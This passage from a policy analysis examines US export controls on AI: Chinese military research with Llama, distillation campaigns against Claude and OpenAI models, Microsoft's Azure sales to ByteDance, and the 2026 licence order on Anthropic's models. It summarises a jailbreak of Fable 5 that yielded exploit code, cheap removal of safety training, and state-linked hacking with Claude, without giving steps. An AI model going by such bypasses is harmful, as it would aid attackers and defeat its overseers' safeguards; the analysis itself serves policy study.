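Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. In a further statement, reported by Tom's Hardware, Meta said the model was outdated and its alleged use largely irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI.

Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She had a fair point about how little they added, but she was comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch, which Meta had already done for them. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned their model on 70,000 conversations in one day, using eight Nvidia chips, for about $300. By their figures, the original training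 of LLaMA-13B took 135,000 chip-hours, roughly 700 times as many. A dataset of this size can improve a model at a narrow task but cannot turn an early, fairly small model into a strong one.

Zhang and colleagues intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and hoped to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. According to Cheung, they argued that it was ready for military question-answering and operational support. But they did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and no public evidence shows that the PLA has deployed it. Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), also at the academy, were more cautious about related technology. In *The impact of multi-modal large language models on open-source audio-visual information research*, published in the same issue of the journal, they judged that models that handle images and sound were still some way from direct use.

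### Llama in electronic warfare research

In an October 2024 paper, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker, described a use closer to weapons. They used Llama 2 to help train a program that jams enemy radar. The program learned by reinforcement learning, here trial and error in simulated air combat, with points for good results. As Cheung explains, Llama chose the overall jamming parameters and the program made rapid adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred. In one simulation this raised the score by about 25 to 31 percent. The researchers set the scoring rules, so the result does not show how much better a real aircraft would be at jamming radar.

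Press accounts of what appears to be the same paper were more dramatic. Chen wrote in *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* that the model could command a drone and that test results suggested it made better decisions than experienced human experts. Chen attributed the work to AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, the training material included classified combat logs and weapons inventories, and the project was still in testing.

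Cheung also found that researchers at the state arms maker NORINCO had explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises, and that police researchers had studied using Llama to process crime reports. Defence researchers found Llama useful for experiments, but none of these papers shows a military system in service.

### Why Llama 2 needed no export licence

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Llama 2 seems to meet this test, because anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download the model and pass it on. It was therefore outside the EAR, and no one needed a US licence for AVIC's researchers to use it, despite AVIC's military ties.

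The first LLaMA is a harder case. Meta approved users one by one, for non-commercial research only, and its *LLaMA License Agreement* did not let them transfer their rights. But on 3 March 2023 someone posted the weights online, and copies spread widely. It is unclear whether such a leak counts as publication under the EAR. If it does not, the model stayed subject to the EAR, and sending it to a blacklisted Chinese university could have required a licence. In 2023, however, BIS had no specific control on model weights. It is also not publicly known how the ChatBIT researchers got their copy. If they downloaded a leaked one, Meta would not have exported the model to them.

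### The ban on military use

Meta's terms for both generations prohibited military use, but they are terms of a private contract, so breaking them is not in itself an export offence. Under the original agreement, a breach automatically ends the user's licence, and any lawsuit must be brought in the courts of San Mateo County, California. A judgment there would have little effect on a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce it against the PLA. The user would also still have the model after the licence ended. A researcher who downloaded a leaked copy may never have accepted the agreement, in which case Meta might have only a copyright claim.

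Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". That is accurate for the PLA, but the restrictions may still deter companies with American customers or assets, which have something to lose in a California court. Meta can also change the terms at any time. In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, it allowed US government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence, according to *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025).

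Acen proposes technical safeguards such as Llama Guard, a separate program that detects potentially harmful outputs. But anyone running the model on their own machines can leave that program out. Safeguards trained into the model are not much stronger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

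### How the law could reach open models

BIS already has precedents for controlling files that anyone can download. In May 2021, after a court ruling took effect, it took over control of files for 3D-printed guns from the State Department. International Trade Insights (2021) explained that BIS would treat posting such a file online as a release to every country, which requires a licence. BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* defines the export of certain encryption software to include causing its download abroad.

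To control open-weight models, BIS would have to add a similar exception to its definition of "published" and put the weights on the Commerce Control List with a suitable reason for control. The control on model weights that BIS issued in January 2025, and no longer enforces, covers only closed models. Congress could also require these changes by statute. Developers would probably challenge them as a restriction on speech, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat a file of billions of numbers.

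It would also be difficult to decide which models to cover. The gun exception concerns files that are ready to make a particular kind of object, while a language model can do thousands of things. BIS could set a limit based on the computation used in training. By a common rule of thumb, this is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about a trillion tokens, which gives

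6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² operations.

That is less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2025 control on closed models begins. A limit set for the most powerful models would therefore not have covered the model behind ChatBIT, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary civilian models. Neither limit would affect copies already in China.

### What withholding a model would still deny the PLA

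When Meta released the first LLaMA, few Chinese models could replace it, but the PLA now has good domestic alternatives. In July 2026 National Law Review summarised tests of two Chinese models by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. In May CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. CAISI also said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of any from an American company. Meta released its last Llama models in April 2025.

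Chinese defence researchers have been using the alternatives. *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, a later paper by Zou, Ding and colleagues with a co-author from AVIC's Chengdu institute, tested GPT and DeepSeek models in a simulation. PLA units also ask for DeepSeek by name in their tenders. For some intelligence work, even a small model is enough. *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法* (Li, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which came partly from a unit under the Central Military Commission, adapted a small model with few resources to pick out details such as names and places from public documents.

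Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple way to think about the value of restriction. In Commey's model, an actor that cannot get a restricted AI model finds an adequate substitute after a random delay. If it finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, the probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Releasing the model therefore adds

ΔC = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

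to the capability the actor could expect to have at that date, where *q* is the model's usefulness to it.

If the PLA could expect to wait eight months for a Chinese equivalent, λ would be 1.5. A year after an American model's release, the release would then add only about 22 percent of the model's usefulness to what the PLA could expect without it. If the expected wait were five years, it would add 82 percent. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek and is only an illustration, since a model that is an adequate substitute for translation can still be a poor one for finding software flaws.

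If the PLA already has an adequate substitute, withholding the American model denies it nothing and may deprive defenders, such as people who maintain software, of a useful tool. Commey finds that restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others, such as criminals with no substitute, or enough lasting damage from an irreversible release. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under permanent control was best in 18 percent of them, and in 32 percent when the assumptions varied more widely. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that fast substitution alone does not justify openness.

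Gomes opposes restriction for a different reason, arguing that it pushes users towards unmonitored systems and providers outside Western regulation. Gomes would instead build verification into the chips that run the models. The argument about displaced users is reasonable for countries that cannot train their own models, but it is weaker for the PLA, which can run Chinese models privately. Verification built into American chips would not cover a military laboratory that uses Huawei chips.

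In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued for open models on commercial and political grounds. According to Fortune (2024), he predicted that a global standard for open models would emerge and suggested that it would be China's if the United States failed to supply one. By mid-2026, about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The United States had not banned open weights, so unrestricted publication was not enough to keep the American lead, but a ban would make it harder to regain.

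Supporters of restriction can reply that the Chinese substitutes depend partly on American work. DeepSeek built a version of R1 on Llama, and American companies accuse it of distilling their models. Earlier restrictions might have slowed China's progress, though new ones could not undo it. The case for restriction is stronger for future models that are ahead of anything in China. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the PLA could gain several months, which might be enough to find and exploit software flaws before defenders fixed them. But the leading American models are already closed, so a ban on publishing weights would for now mostly affect weaker models that the PLA can replace with Chinese ones.

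## OpenAI models sold to Chinese companies through Microsoft

The developers of the leading American models sell access to them without releasing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refuse to sell access to companies in China. But Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years has generally been ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

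In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of training their models on answers from American ones. Most of the accusations concern fraudulent accounts, but a company can also train its models on answers it has paid for.

### Access without the weights

When a ByteDance programmer in Beijing asks an OpenAI model to find a bug in some code, the model runs in an Azure data centre in a place such as Singapore. A few kilobytes of questions and answers cross the border, but the model's weights, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes, stay in the data centre.

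*Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (The Straits Times, June 2026) reported that Microsoft has data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, but that its agreements with OpenAI keep the models out of them because of fears that someone could steal the technology. Keeping the models out of these data centres protects their weights but does not stop customers from saving the models' answers.

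Export law long treated access to a model through the cloud as a service, because the customer never receives the model. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity does not ship an item to the user, so even the Entity List would not clearly prevent such a sale. The rule on support for Chinese military-intelligence organisations could apply to Microsoft, but only if it knew it was supporting one, and an ordinary sale to a technology company does not give it that knowledge.

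In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP called foreign-hosted models a loophole and urged Congress to treat remote access to controlled computing power or model capability as an export. BIS departed from its older approach in a 2026 letter to Anthropic, but the letter did not cover Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models.

### The customers and the ByteDance talks

ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg's sources in an article published by The Straits Times. The figure includes ordinary cloud services, so the amount spent on OpenAI's models is unknown. Other significant customers for AI models are the internet company Tencent, the delivery company Meituan, and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba.

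In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told employees that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. It had grown by 400 percent in one fiscal year and roughly tripled in the next, which would be about a fifteenfold increase over two years. It presumably started small, since Brad Smith told Congress that China accounted for only about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue in 2024.

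Microsoft markets the models for uses such as software development and automated customer service. It is unclear how the Chinese customers use them. Much of their spending supports expansion outside China, and Ant Group said its core products do not depend on anyone else's models. But all four companies also train their own models, and ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, is among the most widely used in China.

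In China, Microsoft sells the models only to established companies, not to individual developers, a restriction that one person familiar with the matter attributed to local regulations. It uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products with the models, but it does not monitor Chinese customers more closely than others. Attempts to build competing products would be hard to detect in any case, because a company that wants its staff to write better code and one that wants to train a coding model may send very similar questions.

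On 18 November 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Microsoft was close to another deal with ByteDance. NDTV Profit described it as a $500 million purchase of cloud services, mainly for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had recently complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were trying to copy its models. Microsoft was also pursuing sales to Alibaba, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*. As of 19 November, neither deal had been announced. Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026) noted that the reports did not show ByteDance breaking its terms.

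The House committee asked Microsoft for a briefing the same day. Its chairman, Moolenaar, said that Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance and that such sales were unacceptable for a Pentagon contractor. Microsoft replied that it takes misuse of its AI services seriously, enforces its terms, obeys the law and honours its agreements with partners. It would not discuss confidential negotiations. Microsoft was defending itself against a charge of illegality that the committee had not made, and it did not address Moolenaar's objection to the sale itself.

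### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer collects many tasks that the student does poorly, such as repairing faulty programs, and sends them to the teacher. The developer saves the responses and discards the bad ones, in this example by running the repaired programs to see whether they work.

The remaining pairs of tasks and answers become training data. A language model produces text one token at a time by giving a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answer more probable, which means reducing

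L = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the task, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing the task and the earlier part of the answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to L. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. Over many examples the student learns patterns that also help with tasks it has not seen. The developer then tests it, finds the remaining weaknesses and collects more answers.

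A teacher model can also grade a student model's repeated attempts at a task, and reinforcement learning then makes the better attempts more likely. The student learns from its own work, but the teacher provides the grades, which may be expensive to get from human experts.

Vicuna, the chatbot that the ChatBIT researchers compared with their own, was an early example because it was trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared.

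A Chinese company benefits longer from an OpenAI model's answers if it trains its own model on them than if its programmers only read them. The company's model gains some of the OpenAI model's capability and keeps working after Microsoft closes the account. It may also lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns. If the company publishes its model's weights, the PLA can obtain the model through contractors, as it has sought to do with DeepSeek's models, and no American company sees the questions the PLA asks it.

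Distillation does not give the student model the teacher's weights, and the student learns little about subjects the developer did not ask the teacher about. It also requires a capable base model and enough chips for training. Distillation therefore helps most when a company already has a good model, which is more likely to be true of ByteDance than of a small military laboratory.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

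Anthropic announced in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI of Beijing and MiniMax of Shanghai had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it wrote to two senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named more companies. The table combines the figures from these disclosures, with the September numbers taken from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

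| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | — | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 |
| February | Moonshot | — | over 3.4 million | part of about 24,000 |
| February | MiniMax | — | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 |
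| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | — |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The two Alibaba counts overlap. If both are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June. That is more than two million a day, consistent with the reported peak of nearly three million. The account totals are harder to reconcile because the larger campaign has far fewer accounts. Anthropic may have counted accounts differently, or the September figure may cover only the busiest period.

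Anthropic gave its most detailed evidence for attribution in February. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These are good kinds of evidence, especially the links to named employees, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records for others to check.

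OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reported attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, the working a model does before giving its final answer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and later found related activity by more than 15,000 users. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it cited no technical evidence. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. It did not say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded.

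In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It lists cloud providers among the routes to American models, which makes Azure's safeguards relevant, though it does not accuse Microsoft's customers as a group.

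Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It says that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then their dates are wrong. These errors are a reason for caution about the advisory's account of which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they do not undermine the whole document.

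China's Commerce Ministry says there is "no factual or legal basis" for the accusations, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, objects that American companies treat a widely accepted industry technique as theft. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and uses it on its own models, but complains that the Chinese companies used false accounts and broke its terms. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the dispute, as a competitor preparing to sell shares to the public.

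Several Chinese laboratories probably collected answers from American models on a large scale. How much this improved their own models is much less certain, because the number of exchanges does not show how many were useful for training or how well the models would have performed without them.

Alibaba is among the six companies in the government's advisory and the seven in Anthropic's September report, while ByteDance is in neither. If Microsoft completes the deal with Alibaba that The Information described, it will sell OpenAI's models to the company that Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign it has found.

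### Evidence of military use

There is no public evidence that ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan or Ant Group has used a model bought from Microsoft for military work. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, according to The Standard's *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). A listing reflects the Pentagon's view of a company's military ties and is not evidence of how its staff use Azure. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the customers' questions are private and Microsoft gives them no special scrutiny.

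The clearest cases of military interest in a hosted American model involve Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two from the September report. In one, a user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude draft a specification for a system that decides when to fire at incoming torpedoes, along with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. In the other, a defence researcher used Claude to write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. At one point, the software's default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries.

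These cases show Claude helping directly with weapons research, without distillation, but not that the PLA bought or fielded either system. Anthropic could investigate them because the questions had passed through its servers, whereas Meta had no record of how the ChatBIT researchers used Llama.

In a third case, Moonshot, a civilian company, gave a likely military user access to an American model, apparently without either the user or Anthropic intending it. Moonshot had been sending some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, according to Anthropic. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to belong to the PLA, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reported. The user presumably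 thought that a Chinese model was answering.

### What a company's own ban achieves

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar policies, but their agreements with Microsoft differ. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 and became non-exclusive in an April 2026 revision, according to Exame. Microsoft sets its own policy on selling OpenAI's models in China, so a Chinese company that OpenAI turns away can buy them from Microsoft instead. Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models there.

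Anthropic's ban also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. When Anthropic announced this rule in September 2025, it set the threshold at more than 50 percent direct or indirect ownership. This would exclude a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which a ban based only on location would allow. A Singaporean company with a large Chinese minority shareholder could still qualify for access. Anthropic also has to know who the customer is to apply the rule, and a fraudulent account hides the customer's identity.

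For large companies such as ByteDance, OpenAI's refusal mainly determines who earns the money and who watches for misuse. The change in who monitors use may work against OpenAI, because it can investigate suspicious activity more easily on its own service than on Azure. After the July campaign, OpenAI said its next step was to ensure that models hosted by partners had the same protections as its own products, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. This implies the protections were not yet equal, at least against this kind of extraction.

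The ban has more effect on buyers that Microsoft also does not serve. An individual developer in China cannot honestly get an account from either company. A defence laboratory would have to deceive a seller or go through a company that already has access. Deception is evidently possible, given the number of accounts that Anthropic found, but a seller that discovers it can close the account without first proving what the user did with the answers. A ban also denies the buyer a dependable contract and technical support, which may matter more to a company that wants to build a product on an American model than to one that only wants to collect training data.

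One argument for selling openly instead is that Microsoft knows its customer is ByteDance and can set conditions or end the contract, while Anthropic has to work out who is behind thousands of false names. Sales also bring revenue to American companies, and ByteDance could use a Chinese model for most ordinary work anyway. But these powers are useful only if Microsoft looks closely at what its customers do. Microsoft reportedly applies the same automated monitoring in China as elsewhere, even to companies that train rival models.

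A government rule could bind both OpenAI and Microsoft, but it would need to define what it forbids. The House Select Committee on the CCP proposes treating distillation as a controlled technology transfer when someone evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that prohibit training a competing model. The last condition would cover a paying Azure customer as well as a fraudulent one. But what counts as an export offence would then depend on each company's contract, and a regulator would still have to prove that saved answers had been used in training. Blacklisting the buyers might not help much. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to the company the following year.

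## Models under export licence: the 2025 weights rule and the 2026 Anthropic letter

The US government has twice tried to put leading AI models themselves under export licence. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on the weights of closed models, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. He withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

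The 2025 rule would not have affected customers who use a model over the internet. The 2026 letter cut those customers off too, which went against BIS's earlier view of remote access.

### The control on closed weights

The weights control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. It added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not necessarily their architecture or supporting code. A model counted as advanced if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took at least 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach that level after about 33 trillion tokens. BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions but expected the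 best ones to do so soon.

Published weights were exempt, as most published software is. So were closed models built on published ones, if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. A company could take a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, add 2 × 10²⁵ of its own, keep the result secret and still export it without needing a licence under this entry.

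BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would no longer have covered American closed models below that level. The exemption makes some sense, since a restriction achieves little when the buyer can download an equally good model. But training operations are only a rough measure of quality, and a closed model can be much better than a larger published one because its developer had better data or methods.

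Under the rule, section 734.9(l) of the EAR also applied US controls to weights that a foreign company trained on certain American-controlled chips, wherever the training took place. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris could have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil. DeepSeek's V3 would have been exempt because DeepSeek published its weights.

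Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. However, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes an exception that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS attached security conditions to storing the weights abroad. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also told cloud companies that helping a company based in a country of concern train a model this large was a warning sign.

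### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. In May, BIS announced plans to rescind the rule, and its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported.

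In July 2026 National Law Review pointed out that BIS had not removed ECCN 4E091 from the Code of Federal Regulations and could start enforcing it again without notice. GAO had concluded in May that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February but withdrew it in March.

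The control on model weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule deleted ECCN 4E091, along with the provision on foreign-trained weights and the exception for American and allied companies. BIS did not replace the control.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and was open to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). (HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the release of Mythos 5 in April, probably because Anthropic had previewed an earlier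 version then.)

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required an individual licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including deemed exports inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

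Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An account may include a billing address or an approximate location, but neither shows whether a person in Chicago is a US citizen or a Canadian on a work visa. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on citizenship and nationality.

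The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A foreign engineer in San Francisco would have needed a licence to use a covered model if they were on a work visa, but not if they had a green card. The 2025 weights rule had been more lenient because it exempted certain permanent employees from the deemed-export requirement.

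### The reported jailbreak and the return of the models

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, shutting off Fable did not deprive the PLA of any capability this jailbreak offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could use the Amazon report to repeat the test.

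Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The government has not published that evaluation.

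Lutnick relaxed the order in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons; Anthropic shuts off every user | Same |
| 26 June | No change | Licence requirement lifted for named organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to the US organisations approved on 26 June |

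Mythos became available again before Fable, the same model with more safeguards, because Commerce could check the users of Mythos, the more dangerous version. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos but still needed a licence for Fable.

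Accounts also differ on how the episode ended. S&P Global called the reversal partial, and National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions. But according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a 30 June letter seen by Reuters that neither model needed an export licence any longer. These accounts can both be true, because the legal requirement ended for both models while Anthropic kept Mythos to a small group, as it had from the start, and was still coordinating with the government on admitting more American and foreign partners.

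In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

### The emerging-technology power

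Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security.

The statute requires controls on such technologies to cover at least the countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, and does not limit which others can be added, so geographic scope is not the problem with this ground. It also mentions informing a particular company that it needs a licence as one form of interim control, so Lutnick could act by letter.

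The procedural difficulty is that the power applies only to technologies the government has already identified as emerging or foundational, through a process that involves several agencies and public notice. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had done this for Anthropic's models and, if not, on what basis it had bypassed the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. That may be right about is-informed letters in general, but it does not answer the House members, because the statute requires identification first, whatever form the control takes. Nothing about the is-informed letters appeared in the Federal Register.

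### The military-intelligence rule

The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export anything subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is for the military-intelligence organisations of China, Russia or certain other countries. The rule also covers military-intelligence end uses, which are, roughly, work on military equipment meant to support those organisations. Under paragraph (b), BIS can impose the requirement on specific exports by telling the exporter that there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such uses or organisations.

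Lutnick wrote that there was a risk of Anthropic's models being diverted to military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A 2025 case described in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives this some support. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who otherwise criticise the letter, accept that the public record gives the finding of risk a factual basis.

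A worldwide licence requirement is harder to justify under a rule about particular countries. The best argument for it is that intelligence officers could have evaded a China-only requirement by using false accounts in third countries. A China-only requirement would also have changed little because Anthropic already refused to serve China and Chinese-owned companies.

But this argument justifies checking customers who might be fronts. It does not show that a Canadian law firm or Anthropic's own staff posed an unacceptable risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence. Nationality is also a poor test, because a foreign intelligence service can borrow or buy an American's account, and the letter did not restrict Americans. The exemptions of 26 June suggest that a narrower order was possible, since Commerce needed only two weeks to clear a list of organisations and their foreign employees.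 Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent". The military-intelligence rule might support a short emergency halt while officials worked out whom they could trust, but it is a weak basis for a lasting worldwide limit.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Neither power helps Commerce unless Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. BIS said in its 2009 advisory opinion that remote use is a service, and it repeated this view in opinions in 2011 and 2014. All three opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

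It is also unclear whether the model is a controlled item. To count as technology, it would have to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The 2025 rule avoided this problem by naming weights as the controlled item.

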